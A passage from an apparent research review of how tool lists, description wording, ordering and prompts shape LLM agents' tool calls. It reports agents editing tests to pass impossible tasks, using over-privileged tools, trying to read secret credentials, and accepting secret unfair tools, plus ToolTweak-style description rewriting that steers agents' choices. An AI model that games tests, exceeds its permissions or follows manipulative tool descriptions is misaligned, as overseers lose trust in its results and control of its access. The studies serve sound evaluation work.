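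GPT-5.6 Sol edited the test in 2 of 7 episodes with the open tools and in none of 7 with the restricted ones. It did so only when it had received the false permission. It considered editing the test in 5 of 7 episodes with the open tools and in 1 of 7 with the restricted ones. Claude Fable 5.1 never edited a test with either set of tools, with or without the false permission. Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't either under these instructions, but it had only two usable episodes with the open tools and the false permission.

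Each condition had only seven episodes. If the tools made no difference, both edits would fall in the open group nearly a quarter of the time. The difference in how often Sol considered the edit is more suggestive, but a split at least as uneven, in either direction, would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

The runs also differed in ways other than convenience. Zhang acknowledges that the open tools gave agents more abilities in general, and that the runs with restricted tools came from an earlier archive. In one task, Sol used the open tools to find the official repair online before it edited the test. The instructions for the restricted tools described the editing tool as only for permitted changes to the source code, while those for the open tools instead specified that restoring an old version of a test would count as editing it.

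The open set also included a tool for writing down thoughts. Zhang used an agent's visible reasoning and messages to judge whether it had considered the edit, so a tool that encourages an agent to record more of its reasoning could raise that count by itself. A better version of the experiment would keep the instructions and abilities the same and vary only the number of steps an edit takes.

### Opportunity and inclination

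A tool reveals an existing inclination if the agent would have taken the same action through any other means it was given. It creates an inclination if it makes the agent more willing to do something it could already do. A bank could test for this second effect by giving an agent two ways to move money, then removing one. If the agent then makes fewer forbidden transfers by the remaining route than it made by that route when it had both, the removed tool was doing more than giving it another way to make them.

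None of these experiments does this, but several show that opportunity alone doesn't explain the results. The agents in ToolPrivBench all had the same tools, yet their rates ranged from 3% to 65%. Yang and colleagues also lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 65% to 27% by training it to prefer ordinary tools, without taking any tool away.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reduce over-privileged choices, those that use more power than the task needs. In one small Qwen model, the training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is evidently a poor guide to whether it will use more power than it needs.

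An agent's goal also affects whether it accepts a tool it has been told is unfair. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered models secret tools for use in competitive games and told them that the tools were unfair to the other players. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time. GPT-4.1 always accepted a tool that gave secret hints when it was instructed to maximise its points, but accepted it only 14% of the time without that instruction. The models had to accept or refuse an explicit offer, so these rates don't show how often they would use such a tool if it were simply listed among their available tools.

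Taking away an opportunity to misbehave can show whether an agent is still inclined to do so. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the source of the tasks in Zhang's experiment, gave earlier models software tests that they could pass only by cheating. When the tests were read-only, cheating fell most for models like Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing them. Other models still cheated without changing the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but this doesn't show that the models were no longer inclined to cheat, because an agent that can't see a test has little idea how to cheat on it.

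In the same study, Zhong and colleagues told agents that they could stop and ask for a person if the task contained an error. The agents could still edit the tests, but GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The agents received an instruction along with the option, so the fall isn't due to the option alone. But much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models seems to have depended on having no accepted way to give up.

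An example from Cartagena and Teixeira may show how a tool could create an inclination to act. Claude recognised that a request was trying to manipulate it and resolved to follow proper security practice. But it then reasoned that the tools had "their own access controls", and tried to read four secret credentials. If that reasoning was sincere, having the tools made Claude more willing to act because it assumed the controls would stop anything that wasn't allowed. However, a model's stated reasoning may not be the real cause of what it does, and this was a single run under a prompt that urged Claude to use tools. Repeating the test with only one change, telling the agent that its tools have no access controls, would show whether the assumption mattered.

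## The wording of a tool's description

A tool's description can inform the model of what the tool does, costs or can reach ("Returns the times of high and low tide at a named port"), recommend the tool ("The best source on tides"), or direct the model to use it ("Call it at every opportunity"). Experiments show that all three can change which tool a model chooses. There is much less evidence on whether wording makes a model use a tool when it doesn't need one.

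### Two tools that differ by a sentence

Faghih and colleagues started with requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each with one suitable tool. They added a second tool that took the same inputs, then edited the second tool's description. They ran each request with the two tools in both orders and counted a tool as used if the model called it at least once with correct inputs and never with incorrect ones.

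Adding confident claims to a tool's description was the most effective type of single edit. One added sentence said that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 used tools with this kind of wording up to about seven times as often as the originals. The sentence both praises the tool and tells the model to call it, so the result doesn't show which part increased the tool's use.

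Other edits had smaller effects. Stating that a tool was actively maintained led GPT-4.1 to use it up to 4.8 times as often as the original, but had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Mentioning a famous company or a large number of users also increased a tool's use. When one description combined several edits, both models used the edited tool over ten times as often as the original.

The published version, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), extends the comparison to 17 models and tests the edits against each other. The models most often chose tools whose descriptions made confident claims or combined several edits. Claims of active maintenance worked best on proprietary models. Faghih and colleagues report that larger models and models trained to reason were about as easy to sway as the others.

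A provider can exploit this. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a tool's name and description, which raised the tool's share of calls from about 20% to as much as 81%. Models chose among five tools, so an even split would give each one 20%. For comparison, they also tested a fixed ending, based on Faghih and colleagues' edits, that combined the confident sentence with claims that the tool was trusted by OpenAI, actively maintained and had 100,000 users. This ending raised the tool's share to 38% with Llama 3.1 8B and to 90% with Grok 3 Mini, with four other models in between.

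In GPT-OSS 20B, one of those four, the share rose from 19% to 76%. The same small open model lost almost none of its answers when Paturi and colleagues gave it a related but useless tool. A model that is good at ignoring an unneeded tool can therefore still be easily swayed when choosing between tools it needs.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier. In the closest replication on newer models, *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) reused the confident sentence. It raised the edited tool's share of choices by 49 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 38 with GPT-5.4-mini. Two identical tools would each get about half of the choices, so the edited tool ended up with roughly 99% and 88%. For GPT-5.4-mini, that is between 7 and 8 to 1, much like GPT-4.1's ratio. The effect has lasted into 2026, at least in small models.

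### Praise and facts

Wang also tested praise that doesn't tell the model to do anything. In the main experiment, each model chose between two tools with the same function, and one description contained an extra phrase. Wang padded the descriptions with neutral text to even out their length, and ran every pair in both orders. The table shows the change in the share of choices that went to the tool with the phrase, in percentage points:

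| Phrase added | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised result | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
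| Technical fact | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

Recommending a tool is evidently enough to change which tool a model chooses. With GPT-5.4-mini, one superlative worked as well as the sentence that both recommends the tool and directs the model to call it. With GPT-5.4-nano, that sentence worked better than a superlative, but the two tests used different baselines. No phrase can add much more than 50 points, so it is also hard to measure how much a direction adds to strong praise.

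Wang concludes that the models gave a checkable fact no more weight than praise. However, the models could not check the fact, and a 9 km grid matters little to someone who only wants to know whether it will rain. A fairer test of whether models use information would include a fact that determines whether the tool can do the job.

Wang praised the unsuitable tool in its description. When a user asked for the weather in Nairobi and the praised tool covered only the United States, neither GPT-5.4-nano nor GPT-5.4-mini chose it. But when the tool was unsuitable because a number was too small, praise made both models choose it more often. GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 16% of these cases without praise and 51% with all four kinds of praise. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on fewer tasks, went from 0% to 21%.

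The mistakes were most common when the numbers were hard to compare. One task involved a 300 MB file, and the tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. GPT-5.4-nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time even without praise, and 80% of the time with it. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the results, and few tasks had numerical limits, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

Putting the limits in separate fields helped GPT-5.4-nano choose the suitable tool. It chose correctly 49% of the time when the descriptions gave a limit in ordinary prose beside praise, 75% when the limits were in fields but the praise remained, and 88% when there were only fields. It also chose correctly 84% of the time from prose without praise, so it could usually compare the tools when there was no praise to distract it.

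The main results cover only two small models. On the three applications that Wang held back for a final check, all four kinds of praise together had a statistically significant effect, but no single kind did. An earlier, less controlled experiment included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose a description full of sales language over a neutral one 68% of the time, though the sales descriptions were also longer and implied extra abilities. The model didn't respond to any single kind of praise.

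Promotional wording seems to matter less among real tools. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models groups of five such tools that could do the same job, such as translating text. Promotional wording had little consistent influence on which tool a model chose. The best predictor was how closely a tool's description matched the request in meaning. However, a simple statistical model using this and other features explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each tool.

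This doesn't contradict the experiments with edited descriptions. Real tools differ in many ways at once, so with only 50 of them, the effect of a few enthusiastic adjectives would be hard to detect. Real providers may also rarely write anything as blunt as "should be called whenever possible". When Blankenstein and colleagues edited the tools' text directly, changes to descriptions shifted the models' choices more than changes to names or inputs did.

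### The order of the list

A tool's position in the list can matter as much as its description. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first of two identically described tools, and the two GPT-5.4 models that Wang tested chose the first tool about 86% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second of two neutrally described tools 79% of the time, so developers can't assume that the first position is always best.

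Blankenstein and colleagues measured the effect of position with five tools. They moved each tool through all five positions and calculated how far the choices were from an even split:

position bias = ½ × (sum over the five positions of |P(i) − 1/5|)

Here P(i) is the share of choices that went to position i. The score is the share of choices that would have to change position for every position to be chosen equally often. A model that always chose the first tool would score 0.8. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.50, GPT-4.1 mini 0.42 and the largest Qwen3 model 0.17.

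Models relied more on a tool's position in the list when they had no strong preference for a particular tool. Wang found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4-nano. Being listed first gave a tool a 72-point advantage when the descriptions were identical, a 47-point advantage when they differed only in wording, and no advantage when one of the tools didn't cover the country in question. Position seems to work partly as a tiebreaker, although GPT-5.4-mini relied on it just as heavily when the wording differed as when it was identical.

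Strong praise in a tool's description could outweigh the tool's position. GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool with all four kinds of praise 98% of the time when it came second, and chose a plain tool 76% of the time when it came first. For GPT-5.4-mini, the two rates were roughly equal.

Adding a tool at the top of a list moves every older tool down one place. This could indirectly change which of the older tools an agent chooses, even if the agent never calls the new one. These experiments don't test for this because they only reorder a fixed set of tools.

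### Which tool, or whether to use one

A ratio of seven to one describes how an agent divides its calls between two tools, not how many calls it makes in total. Suppose 100 people ask for tide times and the agent has two identical tide tools. If praise in one tool's description changes the split from 50/50 to 88/12, the agent still makes 100 calls.

Every request in Faghih and colleagues' experiment came with a suitable tool, so the model usually had good reason to call one. Wang used the setting that forces a tool call, so the models couldn't answer in plain text. Neither experiment can show whether a description that urges the model to use a tool would make it call an irrelevant one, such as a tide lookup when someone asks for the electrical charge of a neutron.

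Researchers could test the effect of wording by repeating Paturi and colleagues' memory questions with one tool and three descriptions, one that only describes the tool, one that also recommends using it and one that also instructs the model to use it. This would show whether stronger wording leads to more needless calls, and whether it makes models answer fewer questions correctly in the runs where they don't call the tool. Ensign and colleagues' work on exit tools comes closer to this test, since rewording the description changed how often models left a conversation they could have continued.

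*AgentPerturb* (2026) roughly compares changing a tool's description with changing which tools are available, using 25 tasks and one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description lowered the success rate the most, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by only about five points. The model had succeeded at only 16 of the tasks before the changes, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Replacing a description can also mislead an agent about a tool it needs, whereas the agent can ignore an irrelevant fake tool, such as one for compressing folders.

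### Labelling tools with their power

Descriptions can also make agents more careful. Parkinson and colleagues tested whether agents would avoid over-privileged tools if each description ended with a label showing the tool's privilege. They used the 544 scenarios of ToolPrivBench, where the ordinary tools, but not the stronger ones, fail on the first call.

In the scenario about changing an employee's manager, an ordinary tool was labeled "[Privilege: write, cost 3/10]", and a tool that changes the database directly was labeled "[Privilege: administer, cost 8/10]". A sentence in the system prompt explained the labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the labels without seeing which tools the benchmark counts as stronger, and people checked samples.

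Parkinson and colleagues ran eight models under five conditions. Besides the default set-up and the labels, they tested an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, the labels and the instruction together, and a control with irrelevant notes. The notes gave each tool's typical response time in the same format as the labels, with a sentence in the prompt to explain them. The table shows how often each model used a stronger tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones:

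| Model | Default | Response times | Privilege labels | Instruction | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 64.7% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 62.3% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 42.5% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.6% | 30.7% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 21.7% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
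| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The labels lowered the rate for every model, although Claude's rate was already so low that its change could easily be due to chance. Llama's improvement is partly misleading, because with labels it called nonexistent tools in 296 scenarios, up from 96, and completed only 45% of tasks, down from 82%.

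### What the response times rule out

Adding labels also lengthens every description and adds a sentence to the system prompt. Either change might have made the agents more cautious, for example by drawing their attention to the descriptions. Adding response times introduced the same kind of text but didn't produce a statistically significant fall in any model, so the improvement must come from the content of the labels.

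The control doesn't show that the labels work only by giving the model information. They describe privilege as a "cost", which implies that less is better and is therefore a mild recommendation. Parkinson and colleagues tried several other versions of the labels on 100 scenarios with the two smaller Qwen3 models. All three versions with a cost (a number, a low-to-high band, and numbers of which 30% were random) reduced early use of stronger tools in both models, by 11 to 23 points. Without a cost, the results were less consistent. Naming only the type of privilege reduced early use by 13 points in Qwen3-8B but didn't help the larger model, and a plain description of the tool's effect made little difference to either. These figures are uncertain by about nine points, but they suggest that the word "cost" may account for some of the labels' effect.

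The partly random version worked, which also means that agents will follow wrong labels. Parkinson and colleagues therefore advise that labels come from a trusted source.

Showing response times significantly increased early use of stronger tools by Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek ended 32.7% of scenarios without calling any tool under the default condition, but only 12.3% when it saw response times. Text irrelevant to the choice therefore changed whether an agent used a tool at all, though each condition ran only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

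### Why labels mostly delayed the use of stronger tools

These rates leave out agents that turned to a stronger tool only after trying each ordinary one once, when a retry would have worked. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show how much this matters:

| Condition | Used a stronger tool early | Used one after trying all ordinary tools | Finished without one | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
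| Response times | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

The labels halved early use of stronger tools, but in most of those runs the agent used one later. The share of runs that finished without one rose by less than three percentage points. The pattern was similar for DeepSeek and the two smaller Qwen3 models. With labels, DeepSeek used a stronger tool in 71.3% of scenarios, up from 62.9%, partly because it ended fewer scenarios without calling any tool. Kimi K2.5 was an exception, finishing 14.2% of scenarios without a stronger tool, up from 5.5%.

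A label indicates which tool the agent should prefer, but not what to do when that tool fails. The instruction adds that the agent should "retry it or try other tools at the same privilege level first". In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. By default, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same stronger tool. With labels and the instruction, it called the first ordinary tool again and published the article.

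Adding labels to the instruction didn't always improve results. GPT-5.2 finished without a stronger tool in 68.9% of scenarios with the instruction alone and 65.8% with both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 30.0% and 20.0%, up from 11.9% by default. Claude already avoided the stronger tools, but it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it needed prompting to try again.

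The instruction combines a preference for less privilege with advice to retry, so the experiment can't separate their effects. For an agent like Claude, the advice to retry may account for most of the improvement. Parkinson and colleagues could test this by adding a condition where they tell agents to retry a failed tool once but don't mention privilege.

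## What an instruction adds to availability

When the toolset stays the same and only the prompt changes, a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the prompt. Such comparisons show how much an instruction changes behaviour beyond the effect of having the tool available. They can also show whether the instruction improves the agent's judgement or only changes how often the agent calls tools.

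Suppose an agent calls the tide tool for 90 of 100 questions about tides and 40 of 100 questions about other things. After an instruction to use the tool sparingly, it calls the tool for 60 of the tide questions and 10 of the others. The agent makes fewer unnecessary calls, but the difference between the two figures is still 50, so it is no better at telling when it needs the tool. If the figures had changed to 88 and 10, its judgement would have improved.

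### A tool that only records a thought

In March 2025, Anthropic tested a tool that does nothing except record a thought. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote some text and the software added it to a log. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* reports results on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow detailed policies. Here are the airline results, from five trials of each of 50 tasks:

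| Set-up | Successful trials | Tasks solved in all five trials |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 33.2% | 5 |
| Tool alone | 40.4% | 5 |
| Extended thinking, no tool | 41.2% | 8 |
| Tool with guidance | 58.4% | 17 |

In extended thinking, the model reasons before it starts its reply. The guidance told Claude to use the tool before acting or replying whenever it received tool results. It also included two worked examples, about cancelling a flight and booking three tickets with bags.

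Adding the tool alone produced 18 more successes in 250 trials, and adding the guidance produced another 45. The tool alone didn't make Claude more reliable, since the number of tasks it solved in every trial was the same with the tool as without it. This condition didn't quite isolate availability, because the tool's description included an instruction to use it "when complex reasoning or some cache memory is needed".

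The text of the page gives different airline figures, 57.0% with guidance and 37.0% with no tool. Neither is a whole number of successes out of 250, so they probably come from another set of runs. Together, the tool and guidance add 20 points in the text and 25 in the table, a difference that doesn't affect the conclusion. A larger concern is that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys, according to Princeton HAL's benchmark results page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

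The guidance encouraged Claude to use the tool, but its worked examples also listed airline rules, such as how many free bags each class of member gets and how many gift cards a customer can pay with. These reminders might have helped Claude even without the tool, if it had written its checks in ordinary text, but Anthropic didn't test this. Anthropic also doesn't report how often Claude called the tool, so it's unclear whether the guidance led Claude to think more often or to think about more useful things.

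On the shop's tasks, Claude succeeded in 81.2% of trials with the tool alone and 78.3% without it. Extended thinking scored 77.0%, slightly below the baseline, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The shop test did not include a version with guidance. In a separate test on software repair, adding the tool raised scores by 1.6% on average, but the tool's description suggested using it at specific points, such as after finding the source of a bug.

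Anthropic told developers that the tool "doesn't change external behavior unless Claude decides to use it", which would mean it has no indirect effect. Anthropic gives no results for runs in which Claude had the tool but didn't call it. Gemini models lost correct answers even when they didn't call a tool they had, so developers can't assume that an uncalled tool has no effect.

The tool is now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic later added a note to the page that recommends extended thinking instead in most cases. Its current models use adaptive thinking, in which the model decides when and how much to reason. Developers can't turn adaptive thinking off in the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

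### Telling models that tools are optional

An instruction can also counteract the effect of a tool's presence. Paturi and colleagues repeated their experiment with four sentences added to the system prompt. In these, they told the models that tools are optional and don't limit what the models may answer, and that the models should use a tool only when a question requires it and otherwise answer from their own knowledge instead of refusing.

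The table shows the effect on the memory questions, which the tool couldn't answer, and on the questions that were meant to need the tool. Each cell gives the percentage without the instruction, then with it:

| Model | Memory questions correct | Tool questions with a call | Tool questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 → 64.4 | 85.8 → 90.0 | 78.8 → 95.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 → 83.6 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 35.0 → 87.2 |
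| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 → 93.8 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 98.6 → 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 93.4 | 98.2 → 98.6 | 95.4 → 86.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 → 95.2 | 94.4 → 72.4 | 84.6 → 79.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 → 97.6 | 99.6 → 89.8 | 86.0 → 85.4 |

The instruction raised the average score on the memory questions from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss the tool had caused. Llama gained the most, at 45.6 points. In conversations with an earlier tool call, the instruction also raised Flash-Lite's score from 39.0% to 72.2%.

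For Flash-Lite, the instruction mostly reduced the indirect effect. Without the instruction, the model called the tool on only 7.8% of the memory questions, so at least 33 of the 41 points it gained with the instruction must come from questions on which it had previously made no call.

GPT-OSS and Grok had little to gain, because they already answered nearly all the memory questions. The instruction made GPT-OSS call the tool on 23% fewer of the questions meant to need it, and its judgement about when to call the tool got worse by the measure described earlier. Without the instruction, it called the tool for 94.4% of tool questions and 2.4% of memory questions, a gap of 92 points. With the instruction, the gap is at most 72.4 points, even if the model made no needless calls.

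This lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by 4.8 points, less than we might expect. The model must have answered at least 7% of the tool questions correctly without calling a tool. Some of them don't strictly need one. For example, a capable model can work out the definite integral of x² from 0 to 2 by itself.

Paturi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the instruction restores answers to memory questions but discourages models from using the tool when they need it. This fits GPT-OSS, but not all the other models. With the instruction, Flash-Lite called the tool slightly more often on the tool questions and answered more of them correctly. Llama called it almost every time with or without the instruction, yet its score on these questions rose by 52 points, so the instruction must have changed what it did after calling the tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro also called the tool as often as it did without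 the instruction, but its score fell by almost nine points.

Paturi and colleagues don't report how often models called the tool on memory questions once they had the instruction. Without it, Llama called the tool on 76% of them, so its large gain could come from making fewer needless calls or from answering properly after them. The instruction also combines several messages, including a statement that tools don't limit what the model can answer, which may correct a misunderstanding, and an order not to refuse, which directly demands the behavior the test measures. Testing these sentences separately would show which one matters.

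### Asking for fewer calls

In those tests, the tool was no use for the memory questions. An agent's decision is harder when the tool would work but the agent may not need it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation, called When2Tool. Its main test has 2,250 short tasks, divided equally into easy, medium and hard. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask the agent to multiply numbers in the billions or look up a fact about an invented place.

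Six open models attempted the tasks with five versions of the prompt. Qwen3-32B made this many calls with each:

| Instruction about tools | Calls on 2,250 tasks |
|---|---|
| Use is mandatory | 2,559 |
| None | 2,404 |
| Only if necessary | 2,394 |
| Expensive, use sparingly | 1,912 |
| Do not use any | 451 |

With no instruction, Qwen3-32B already made more than one call per task on average, so making tool use mandatory added few calls. Asking the six models to use tools only if necessary also made almost no difference, reducing calls by an average of 0.06 per task and lowering accuracy by one percentage point. Banning tool use reduced calls much more, but Qwen3-32B still made some.

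To compare savings with losses, Sun and colleagues calculated:

accuracy cost per saved call = change in accuracy / calls saved per task

When Qwen3-14B was told to use tools sparingly, it made 0.59 fewer calls per easy task and its accuracy on those tasks fell by 8.8 points, or about 15 points per call saved. On hard tasks, it made 0.47 fewer calls and its accuracy fell by 27.3 points, or about 58 points per call saved. Sun and colleagues conclude that such prompts reduce calls indiscriminately and that this disproportionately harms performance on hard tasks.

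However, a missed call naturally costs more on a task the model can't do alone. The price would be higher on hard tasks even if the model skipped calls at random, so it says little about the model's judgement. The number of calls saved at each level of difficulty is better evidence, because a model with good judgement would save many on easy tasks and almost none on hard ones. These are the results for the instruction to use tools sparingly:

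| Model | Accuracy, no instruction | Accuracy, "sparingly" | Calls saved per easy task | Calls saved per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 70.7% | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 77.3% | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 93.3% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 84.2% | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The two smaller Qwen models cut both needed and unneeded calls, and their accuracy fell sharply. But Qwen3-32B cut about five times as many calls on easy tasks as on hard ones and lost less than one point of accuracy. Llama became slightly more accurate. It had been making nearly two calls per task, and many of the calls it dropped, even on hard tasks, seem to have been unnecessary.

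The difficulty levels are only a rough guide to which calls are needed. Without tools, the models solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks and 16% of the hard ones. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, solved only 37% of the easy tasks, so calling a tool was often justified even on those.

The same instruction had different effects in a smaller test where each task had three linked steps. Qwen3-4B went from 1,719 calls to 83 without losing accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 62.4% to 67.6% when told to use tools sparingly, and to 77.8% when told it must use them. An instruction evidently does more than raise or lower the rate of tool use, because two opposite instructions both helped Llama.

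Asking a model to assess whether it needs a tool before acting can improve its judgement. When instructed to use tools sparingly, Qwen3-14B made 1,020 calls and was 77.3% accurate. With the assessment added, it made about as many calls (1,034), but its accuracy rose to 85.5%. It also saved more calls on easy tasks and fewer on hard ones. Part of the accuracy gain may come from the reasoning helping it solve the tasks.

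The extra step badly hurt the performance of the two Llama models. They wrote that they would call a tool but almost never produced a valid call, and accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. A developer who looked only at the number of calls might have concluded that the instruction worked well.

### Naming one way to stop

Instructions can also affect which action an agent chooses when it can't finish a task. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang gave agents impossible repair tasks and made them choose one of seven actions at each turn, including escalating to a human, refusing and stopping. Zhang compared two system prompts that listed the same actions and offered the same restricted tools.

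One prompt told agents to stay within their authorised scope and not to modify the tests, but didn't tell them how to end an impossible task. The other, adapted from ImpossibleBench, told them to STOP if they found a flawed test. Here is how often Claude Fable 5.1 escalated:

| What the agent was told about the test | Scope wording | STOP wording |
|---|---|---|
| Only that no correct repair could pass it | 6 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
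| Another agent had edited it without penalty | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Another agent had edited it and the edit was reversed | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| False permission to edit it | 6 of 6 | 0 of 7 |

Overall, Fable escalated in all 25 episodes with the first prompt and in 6 of 28 with the second. The other models also escalated less often with the second prompt, with GPT-5.6 Sol going from 6 of 28 episodes to none of 14 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 15 of 26 to none of 17. When the three models worked as a team with a shared message board, the number of escalations across seven runs fell from 15 to 1.

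Fable respected the ban on editing the test under both prompts, but the wording affected how the episode ended. This matters to a developer because an agent that escalates asks a person to deal with the problem, while one that simply stops may leave someone else to discover it.

Zhang attributes the change to the sentence telling agents to stop. This is plausible, because Fable sometimes cited that sentence when explaining its decision. But the prompts differ in other ways. The second doesn't mention authorised scope, encourages agents to keep trying when tests fail, and gives STOP as the way to finish a task. The runs with the first prompt also came from an earlier archive. A cleaner test would add or remove only that sentence about stopping.

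Under the STOP wording, Fable escalated six times in the 14 episodes where it was told that another agent had edited the test, and never in the other 14. Chance alone would seldom produce such a split. Fable may have treated another agent's violation as worth reporting, even though its instructions said to stop.

### Developers' advice on forceful wording

AI companies now warn developers that strongly worded instructions can cause needless tool calls. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did. A prompt written to make an older model use a tool often enough may therefore make these models overuse it.

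Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". It also warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes too many calls, and suggests telling the model to use the tool when it would improve its understanding of the problem. The advice is for particular models, and Anthropic tells developers to test it before applying it to other models.

OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.5, according to a summary by gu-log (2026). Developers should keep words like "always" and "must" for strict requirements, such as safety rules and output format. For decisions about when to search or use a tool, they should give the model a decision rule, such as to gather only enough evidence to answer correctly. KOCPC, a technology site, reports the same advice.

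Some of OpenAI's earlier guidance was much more forceful. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* quotes a sample prompt that began "You MUST plan extensively before each function call". The prompt was meant to make the model plan more carefully when its reasoning mode was off, not to make it call more tools.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This suggests that these models didn't need most of the instructions for that kind of work. The result doesn't show how the cut affected the number of tool calls, or behaviour that the tests don't measure.

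Anthropic's advice on where to put instructions has also changed. In 2025, it found that long or complex guidance on the "think" tool worked better in the system prompt than in the tool's description. It now puts instructions for using Claude Code's tools in their descriptions.

Neither company's advice includes figures on how often models call a tool under the forceful and the softer wording. To judge whether softer wording improves decisions, a developer would need to count calls both on requests that need the tool and on requests that don't. Otherwise, a prompt could look like an improvement even though it makes the agent skip necessary searches, as the instruction to use tools sparingly did with Qwen3-14B.

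## Defaults in people and in agents

A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing, so it needs no instruction. Defaults have had some of the largest effects in research on human choice. A tool on an agent's list is not a default, because the agent has to act to use it. The research on defaults therefore doesn't directly explain why an agent calls a tool it doesn't need.

### What happens after a blank reply

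A model normally writes something at every turn, so it isn't obvious what doing nothing would mean for an agent. One test is to imagine that the model's reply is blank. An option is the default if it would take effect anyway and the agent could have chosen something else.

| Set-up | What follows a blank reply | The default |
|---|---|---|
| The tide tool is on the list | No lookup | Not calling the tool |
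| The software looks up the tides unless the agent declines | A lookup | The lookup |
| A payment goes through after a minute unless the agent cancels it | A payment | The payment |
| The software forces a call | A blank reply is impossible | None, because the agent can't decline |
| The model has a habit of calling the tide tool | No lookup | Not calling the tool |

A tool call can also have defaults within it. If the tide tool had an optional input for units and the software used metres whenever the agent left it out, metres would be the default. Preselected settings like this are probably the most common defaults in real toolsets.

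Adding the tide tool to an agent's tool list doesn't change the default, which is not to look up the tides. If agents tended to stay with defaults, as people do, they would be less likely to call a new tool.

The same setting can be a default for one chooser but not for another. Developers who don't specify a setting for tool calls get `auto`, so `auto` is their default. The agent never chooses this setting, and if it returns a blank reply under `auto`, it calls no tool.

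A model's trained habit of calling tools differs from a default set in software, although both determine what happens when nothing in the task gives a reason to do otherwise. In Soni's test, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on nearly every task that needed none. People might well say that it calls tools "by default", but this is a habit, like a customer's habit of always ordering coffee. A café that brings coffee unless customers refuse it has a default. If a developer puts a different model into the same software, the habit may disappear, but any default remains. Changing a default means editing the software, whereas changing a habit takes new training or a different prompt.

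### Organ donors and savers

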